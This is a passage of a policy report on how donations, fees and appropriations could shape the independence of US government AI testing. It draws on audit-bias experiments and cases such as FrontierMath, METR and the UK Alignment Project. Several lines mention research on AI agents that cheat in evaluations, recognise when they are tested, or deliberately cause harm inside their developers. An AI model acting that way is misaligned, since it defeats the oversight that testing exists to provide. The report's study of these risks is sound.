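The comparisons of drug trials could not rule out unrecorded differences between funders. Experimenters can rule them out by randomly assigning who pays the tester. The most relevant such experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure pollution from factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants that could pollute heavily to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and smoke. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of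 Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which made four changes:

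- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

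Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the usual system. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants combined.

| System | Auditors reported within the limit | Colleges found within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but did not end them. For dust and soot, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings under the new system still fell just below the legal limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings. Under the usual system, the figures were 73 per cent for the auditors and 19 per cent for the colleges.

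Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported fewer readings as within the limit at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported accurately. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for narrowly exceeding a limit, but did so more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the usual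 system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and the researchers expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody checked the work. Without random assignment, plants could go on hiring lenient auditors, so auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Even with random assignment, the old price would not have covered the cost of the work.

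There is some evidence that paying for accuracy affected the reports. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This evidence is weaker than the main result because something else could have changed at the same time.

A NIST foundation would most naturally supply the central pool, but the trial doesn't show that a pool is enough by itself. The Gujarat pool also held money raised for the study, not the plants' money. If AI developers funded the pool, a developer who disliked a result could not choose another tester but could stop giving. The unannounced checks would probably transfer better to AI testing. A second team could rerun a random fifth of a contractor's tests, although two competent teams might disagree about how dangerous a model is more than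 two chemists would about a soot measurement.

The regulations also fixed the list of pollutants, and the experiment did not change it, so auditors could bias the results but could not choose which pollutants to test. If plants had been able to pay for more air tests while the water tests went undone, none of the four changes would have stopped them. The plants cleaned up because they feared a regulator that could cut off their electricity, which CAISSI cannot do to a developer.

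Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warned that the results might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Bias that testers don't notice

Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have invented readings. An AI evaluator is more likely to face an honest judgement call, such as whether a model that completed half of a cyberattack is dangerous. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can judge impartially while they work for an interested party.

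In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors at a large American accounting firm read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an investor considering buying a stake in it. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. The first group's own valuations were also more favourable to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

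The effect is modest and there was no real client. But these auditors had good reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

The next experiment was designed to separate pay from loyalty. It put 112 volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated what the company was worth. They earned extra money if they came close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, although both had read the same information. Since an accurate answer paid better, they probably believed their own estimates.

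Some advisers received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some could win future business from the client. The type of pay did not significantly affect the bias. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser received a flat fee, and the bias appeared even among advisers who never met their clients.

The advisers knew that their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

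These results are a reason not to assume that a flat fee makes a tester neutral. They are weaker evidence that the form of pay doesn't matter. The second experiment had only 56 advisers, about nine for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The advisers had also just helped one side in a negotiation, which a tester need not do. A foundation could refuse to hire contractors who also advise developers. It could also hide donors' names from testers, though they would probably guess the donor if a developer paid for a test of its own model.

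The Gujarat experiment is more encouraging, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully once their incentives changed. But changing incentives may not be enough when evaluators sincerely misjudge a borderline result. Unlike an auditor who invents a reading, they don't know that they have anything to correct, so they may need a second opinion from someone with no link to the donor.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

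The NIST bill relies heavily on disclosure, which is meant to help readers allow for a donor's influence. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can leave them worse off.

The experiment used 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, guessed each jar's value after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others, the advisers, could examine the jar closely and send an estimator a written suggestion. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In some of the cases where advisers gained from high guesses, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

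The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The table shows the main results from the fuller account in Cain's dissertation.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

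Estimators distrusted advice somewhat more when it came with a disclosure, but not enough to offset the $4 that advisers had added to their suggestions. A flaw in the experiment was that the students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought an estimator closer to the true value.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) extended this work in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Their main study used house prices, which people can judge better. According to Cain's dissertation, 261 people took part, and the four houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000. Clients who received the disclosure discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, and they earned over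 a third less per house than clients who knew nothing of the conflict.

Advisers who expect distrust may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel that misleading someone is fair once they have given a warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. There is less support for the second explanation. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes failures to reproduce an earlier finding that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. The largest attempt had 940 participants. But that finding concerned donations rather than advice, and advisers could exaggerate for strategic reasons even without moral licensing.

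The main result on disclosure has held up better. In 2019 Sah repeated the house experiment and again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. There was little or no sign that it changed clients' estimates, but when Sah combined the two experiments, clients were financially worse off with disclosure. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other replication. In experiments from 2018, however, Sah found that disclosure makes advice less biased in some settings.

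Researchers disagree about what happens outside the laboratory. Feedback, penalties and professional norms may limit the harm. But *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) added reputations to the coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse. It also concluded that disclosure rules may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, but a government test centre has few direct competitors.

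Virtually all the early experiments studied conflicts that advisers could not avoid, as Carnegie Mellon University pointed out when it announced newer research by Sah and Loewenstein. A NIST foundation, by contrast, could refuse a gift, and might do so more readily if it had to explain the gift in public. Disclosure might therefore do more good before the foundation accepts the money than after a test report comes out. A reader who learns that a developer paid for a reassuring report still can't tell how much to discount it, and publishing the full method and data would help that reader more than disclosing the payment.

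### How readers react to a funder's name

A donation can also reduce trust in a sound test. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 503 American internists (specialists in adult medicine) short summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 took part. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary disclosed about funding.

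The internists were good at telling strong methods from weak ones. But when a drug company had funded a trial, they rated it as less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug, according to NEJM Clinician. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the NIH. Company funding counted against good and bad trials about equally, Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012).

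This worried the researchers. Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure", should be a main test of its credibility. Yet some distrust is reasonable, given the record of company-sponsored trials. Careful work may not win back trust in a donor-funded test centre. If readers behave like these internists, they will mark down an excellent test as much as a poor one.

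NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions an important limit of the study. The internists knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying reactions to funding, so they may have given funding more attention than usual. Two later experiments concealed their purpose and found no clear loss of trust.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials, with the drug's name removed. On a ten-point scale, naming the company raised confidence by 0.2 points, while naming the company and listing the authors' ties to it lowered confidence by 0.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was designed to detect only large effects, and its results are consistent with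 disclosing both lowering confidence by as much as 1.3 points.

In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of a summary about an invented antipsychotic drug. The psychiatrists rated it 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not. They strongly agreed that a drug company can influence results (8.0 out of 10 on average), but apparently did not apply this belief to the summary. They found favorable results less credible than unfavorable ones, regardless of who funded the study.

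The loss of trust probably depends on whether readers notice the funder. A busy doctor can miss a line at the bottom of a summary, but journalists and rival developers are unlikely to miss a donation behind a favourable report on the donor's model. CAISI's name on the report might help, as the NIH's did with the internists. But a NIST foundation would combine a government agency's name with company money, and none of these experiments appears to have tested that combination.

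### Experiments on AI testing

No published experiments appear to randomly vary who pays an AI evaluator, or what readers of the same AI test report learn about its funding. Both kinds of experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give professional evaluators identical records of a model attempting a cyberattack, tell half of them that the developer was paying and the other half that Congress was, and compare how dangerous the two groups judged the model to be. They could then show policymakers the same finished report with different statements about its funding.

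Studying agenda bias would require a different kind of experiment. In all the studies described here, the researchers chose the question in advance, whether about the soot in a chimney or the price of a house, so they could detect bias only in the participants' answers. A foundation could instead randomly offer outside teams either restricted or unrestricted grants and ask each team to propose its next tests. Experts who did not know which grant each team had been offered could then rank the proposals by urgency. CAISSI is too small to provide enough teams, but a foundation that funded many outside groups might have enough.

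## Privately funded AI evaluation so far

Private money, computing power and access to models already support much AI safety work, including some that governments run. Most of these arrangements are only a few years old, and no outside body appears to have investigated any of them in depth.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The closest existing parallel to a NIST foundation with AI companies among its donors is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart. The project pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as people intend and how to prevent the systems from causing harm even if they try to cause it. The money does not fund the institute's own tests of companies' models, so donor companies, unlike the alcohol companies in MACH15, are not paying for an evaluation of their own products.

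The project launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Its backers included British and Canadian public bodies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The announcement doesn't say how much the other companies gave. The FNIH statute would require an American health foundation to publish those figures for gifts of money.

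*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the selection process. Staff judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. They then helped shortlisted applicants write full proposals, which a separate panel assessed. But each funder could "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. A corporate funder could therefore have influenced which researchers received money, which a strict firewall would forbid.

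Donors could also affect what researchers publish. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and its funding source, and advised them to settle these with the funder before releasing results. It expected more limits when private investors took a stake in a company than when researchers received an ordinary grant.

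In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI denied influencing the selection of projects and said its money only increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could support. This is plausible because full proposals were due in October 2025 and OpenAI's gift became public on 20 February 2026, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Anthropic and Amazon joined before applications closed, so the timing does not support the same defence for them. Neither the institute's announcement of the awards nor OpenAI's statement reports whether any funder scored applications.

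The choice of grant winners shows little sign of corporate influence. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to build a system whose checking component pursues as few goals of its own as possible. Companies that sell AI agents have no obvious commercial reason to prefer such work.

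OpenAI did, however, describe the research it wanted outsiders to do. It argued that leading developers are best placed to do work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, and that independent teams should explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas". This division of labour may be efficient, but it would leave most close study of the companies' models to the companies themselves.

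The project's advisers also have ties to AI organisations that are separate from any donation. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers will "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero. Another, Zico Kolter, is listed on the project's website as a Carnegie Mellon professor. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported at the launch that he was also on OpenAI's board. There is no public sign that either adviser helped choose the grants, and most senior experts in such a small field have similar ties. However, the website does not mention Kolter's link to OpenAI, which later became a donor.

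When it announced the awards, the institute said it would open another round in summer 2026. It now says on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely that year. A second round would let outsiders check whether the research priorities changed after OpenAI and Microsoft joined.

### Singapore's AI Verify Foundation

In Singapore, companies have a formal vote on the direction of the AI Verify Foundation, a public testing body that develops open-source software organisations use to test their own AI systems. According to its *About the Foundation*, the foundation is a nonprofit owned by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

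Under the AI Verify Foundation's charter, each "premier member" appoints one representative to a governing committee. These representatives elect the chair, and only they can vote on other matters. The committee advises on strategy and sets the direction for developing the software, so the members influence which tests the foundation builds. Separate agreements set the terms of membership, including any fee, so the charter does not show how much, if anything, the member companies pay.

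Premier members of the AI Verify Foundation have included Google and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the Singaporean state investor Temasek. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, Aicadium said it was committed to developing "third party AI test lab capabilities", so it probably had a business interest in which tests became standard.

The government could presumably overrule the members, since it owns the foundation and company law gives them no rights in it. Anyone can inspect the code and spot a test that is too lenient, but they can't see from the code which tests the committee chose not to build, and the committee meets in private unless it decides otherwise. The charter also has no rule like the one in the NIST foundation bill, which would make board members step aside when a decision affected their employer. Nobody appears to have studied whether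 companies have kept awkward tests out of the software.

### NIST's AI consortium

American companies can already contribute to NIST's AI work without going through a foundation. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited more companies, universities and nonprofits to join free of charge, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). Most new members must sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard federal contract for joint research. The law on these agreements allows a company to contribute money, staff or equipment but bars the agency from paying the company.

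NIST chooses the members and published 13 focus areas with the invitation, including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, healthcare, law enforcement, agriculture and methods of evaluation. It alone decides who may take part in national security research. On paper, these powers give it firmer control of the agenda than the Singaporean government has under AI Verify's charter.

Among the consortium's members, a large developer can lend engineers to the areas it cares about most, while a small civil rights group may struggle to send anyone. This is an inference from the members' resources, because no public study seems to have examined who does the consortium's work.

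Rejecting a NIST foundation would not keep developers' staff and equipment out of NIST's AI research, because the consortium already brings them in. A foundation would mainly add larger sums of money, donors who take no part in the research, and fundraisers with a reason to please those donors.

### The dispute over RAND

In 2023, a dispute arose over a philanthropic donor's influence on NIST, although the donor had given the agency nothing. On 2 November, three days after President Biden ordered the creation of the AI Safety Institute, NIST staff told House Science Committee aides that they planned to give research grants to two outside groups. NIST had not announced a competition for the grants, and it did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December.

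Six members of the committee, three from each party, objected in a letter to NIST's director on 14 December. They complained that outside AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and give no evidence for their claims. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) described the letter as a request for details of the institute's funding methods and oversight.

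The letter did not name either group. In the news story *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, two anonymous people identified one of them as RAND, a large policy research organisation. RAND had received more than $15 million for AI and biosecurity work that year from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and often prioritises preventing catastrophes. RAND's chief executive belonged to the movement, and RAND's senior staff had contributed heavily to Biden's order.

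According to the same story, many researchers thought effective altruists exaggerated catastrophic risks, and warned that they might distract regulators from the harm AI was already doing. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, saw the letter as a sign that Congress was noticing political views "wrapped up in scientific language". NIST replied that it maintained its scientific independence, was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

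RAND's grants and its role in Biden's order are documented, but the claim that Open Philanthropy influenced NIST's choice is an inference. NIST may have approached RAND because few other organisations had people who could study dangerous AI capabilities, but philanthropic money had helped pay for that expertise. When a donor funds experts on one danger for years, a government in a hurry is more likely to hire them. Similarly, in Holman and Bruner's model, a public agency rewarded scientists whom a company's money had already made productive. A rule on gifts to NIST would not have applied, because Open Philanthropy gave the money to RAND.

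Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte both signed the letter criticising NIST for planning to award money without open competition, according to the Office of Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Six months later they were backing the NIST foundation bill. The foundation could also award money without an open competition unless its board adopted a stricter policy.

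### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A sponsor can gain from a test without changing any result. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, uses to measure AI models' ability. Epoch approached several possible funders, and OpenAI agreed to pay for 300 problems. The table shows the rights each party had, based on Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

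| | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the 300 problems | Yes | No | No |
| Access to the problems | All | All | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
| Access to the solutions | All but 50 | All | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
| Testing of models | Can test its own models in-house | May test any model and publish the results | Depend on Epoch |

Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model on 20 December, with a record FrontierMath score of about 25 per cent. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in its paper for "support", but did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. Epoch confirmed OpenAI's access in January 2025, after *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*,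 a post on the web forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the company's role.

Epoch's accounts of the contract differed. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied on the forum that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying. Epoch later said that it had been free to tell the mathematicians an AI company was sponsoring their work, and that it should have done so more consistently. Both statements can be true if the contract let Epoch mention a company but not name it.

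Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it broke this promise. But commenters on the forum pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on them. Developers test many small changes to a model to find out which ones help, and OpenAI could use the problems to score each version. A competitor would usually learn only how its finished model performed when Epoch tested it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used its access this way.

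At first, no outsider could check o3's score properly. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen, and could not vouch for the score until it had used that set. Besiroglu's reply implied that Epoch already had the set. Glazer personally believed that OpenAI had reported the result accurately.

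Epoch AI has since improved its disclosure. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It also reports that Epoch corrected or removed 42 per cent of the problems in June 2026 because of errors. No evidence links the errors to OpenAI's funding, but they show how much a benchmark can need outside checking. OpenAI's control over who could see the problems made this harder, although Epoch would have had to keep most of them secret anyway.

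Epoch wanted a hard mathematics benchmark before OpenAI agreed to sponsor one, so the idea did not come from OpenAI. But high mathematics scores impress customers and investors, and OpenAI might not have funded a test of whether models deceive their users.

The NIST foundation bill's disclosure rules do not mention who owns a test or who can see its answers. In FrontierMath's case, readers needed those facts at least as much as the sponsor's name.

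### METR and the AI Safety Fund

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, avoids this kind of dependence by refusing developers' money. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of the leading developers or donations made at their direction. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR would accept gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding.

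METR can afford the stricter rule because it receives large donations. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, raised about $38 million for METR and RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). About $17 million of that was for METR. In August 2026, METR reported around $71 million in new commitments over six months, roughly seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

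These donors do not sell AI models, but they can shape the agenda by choosing whom to fund. METR believed that dangerous capabilities were urgent, and it attracted donors who agreed. This resembles the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner model, except that the funders here are philanthropists. Donors do not have to restrict their gifts or ask METR to change its plans, because those who prefer other questions can fund another group. METR accepts donations through an online platform that passes them on without restrictions, according to its *Why donate?*.

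METR does take in-kind help from developers, who give it access to models and "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and developers normally charge for them. Barnes acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free access as an example.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in 2026, examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review confidential evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then decide what confidential evidence METR could publish. The companies had no editorial control over METR's conclusions, but they could keep embarrassing confidential facts out of the public report.

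METR's own rules also limit what outsiders can learn. Its confidentiality policy covers its funding, its relationships with developers and its access to unreleased models, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR still names many of its donors, and developers would be unlikely to share unreleased models without such a policy.

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with contributions from those four companies and several philanthropists. The fund was meant mainly to help independent researchers develop new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Pooling the money makes it harder for one company to favour its own model, but does not protect against preferences the companies share. The mix of donors alone does not show whether the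 companies have steered the fund's grants, which remains an open question.

### Access to models as a form of influence

A ban on corporate donations would not make CAISSI independent of developers. It needs access to a model before release if its findings are to affect that release. It may also need a version that does not refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide what the model can do. Evaluators may also want to read the model's written reasoning to find out whether it recognises a test. Developers of closed models control all of this and can withhold it whether or not they donate.

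Free computing credits can influence a result even when the testers are honest. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt, and each attempt costs $30 in tokens. The table shows what happens in a test with 100 such tasks.

| Attempts per task | Total cost | Share of tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | 5% |
| 10 | $30,000 | 40% |
| 50 | $150,000 | 92% |

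An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, so the last row describes the danger best. If the developer gives the testers $30,000 in credits and they stop when the credits run out, they will report a success rate of about 40 per cent. That figure is correct for ten attempts, but a reader could easily mistake it for the limit of what the model can do.

CAISSI could buy the extra tokens with public money or unrestricted gifts. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). At $150,000 each, 40 evaluations would cost $6 million. That would be a serious expense for CAISSI, but a larger budget could cover it.

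Private funding does not give evaluators access to a model if its developer refuses. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR's ability to audit companies would depend partly on their willingness to provide "the necessary access". Developers may also have practical reasons for limiting access. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, who appears to have inside knowledge, describes how hard it was for Anthropic to keep a model running for METR while rebuilding its systems. The commenter proposes that whenever at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too.

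By May 2026 CAISI had signed voluntary testing agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, and had renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer could offer early access for tests of cyberattacks but not for tests of deception. No published evidence shows that any developer has done this, though outsiders would find it hard to detect.

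CAISSI depends less on the developer when a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, so CAISSI could test it without the company's cooperation. The leading American developers don't publish the weights of their best models. CAISSI can therefore investigate some Chinese models more freely than the strongest American ones, which could lead it to publish more about flaws in foreign models. The government has also told it to study foreign models, so it would be difficult to tell how much of any imbalance came from easier access.

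### Which tests different donors might favour

Developers would probably favour tests that show their models' abilities, as FrontierMath did for OpenAI, or their strong safeguards. Safety-minded philanthropies are more open about their priorities. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises wealthy donors, is concerned about cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that undermines human oversight. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations more worried about AI's present effects on society, was announced in October 2025 and has committed $500 million over five years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Humanity AI*.

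The table separates what such donors have funded or promised from what they might want from CAISSI, which is inference.

| Donor | On record | Tests it might favour | Tests it might neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark and outside alignment research | Useful abilities, strong safeguards, flaws in rivals' models | Deception, harm inside the company |
| Safety-minded philanthropies | The Audacious Project funded tests for dangerous capabilities | Loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks | Discrimination, privacy, everyday errors |
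| Critics of present harms | Humanity AI committed $500 million, though not specifically to testing | Discrimination, surveillance, effects on workers | Rare catastrophes |

Donors do not always fit these predictions. Four developers let METR investigate harm inside their own companies, although the table suggests they would avoid this. They may have wanted to know the answer, or worried about looking worse than competitors who took part. Philanthropists also pay for work with no direct link to catastrophe. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026 and had earlier earmarked $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

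CAISI's official focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons overlaps considerably with the priorities of safety-minded philanthropies, but much less with those of people worried about discrimination or surveillance. Donors' influence would be harder to notice when their gifts fall within that focus. A developer's gift for more cybersecurity tests would look like support for the government's own plan, even if it drew staff away from biological threats, whereas a gift to test hiring software for racial bias would look like an obvious departure from the remit.

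CAISSI has also published research beyond these three dangers, on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a problem closer to the fear of losing control of AI. A philanthropist who paid for more of this research might therefore be expanding work that CAISSI's experts already wanted to do.

The government also has its own interests. NIST directs CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. A centre with these duties has a reason to avoid alarming findings about American models, even if no company gives it anything. A donor who paid for a neglected test of those models could therefore make its agenda more balanced.

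## How donations compare with fees, levies and appropriations

Donations are one way to pay for testing. Congress can also appropriate tax money or pass a law that makes companies pay a fee or a levy. A company owes a fee when it uses a service, such as a product review, while a whole industry owes a levy whether or not anyone examines a particular company that year. CAISSI currently runs on public money, and its experience in 2026 is a test of whether public funding keeps a testing body independent of the government.

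### Who ran CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he lasted only four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post account that officials acted once they realised Burns had worked at Anthropic. The department said it picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). If the press accounts are right, the White House was objecting to one company with which it was already in a dispute, although a director who has just left a developer does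 have a possible conflict of interest.

Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but had not done so by early November.

The centre also had to pause its public reports in June 2026, on instructions from administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the centre had kept testing models and publishing results after its 2025 renaming, when many expected it to turn from safety to promoting AI. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for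 cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI security, and the centre went on testing internally.

That order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, supported the order's security aims but asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, pointed out that the centre, in its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek, had warned American businesses about security flaws.

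Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system could help an attacker. But a pause on all reports also withholds findings that would not help attackers, such as a test's overall score or a warning that a model's safeguards are weak.

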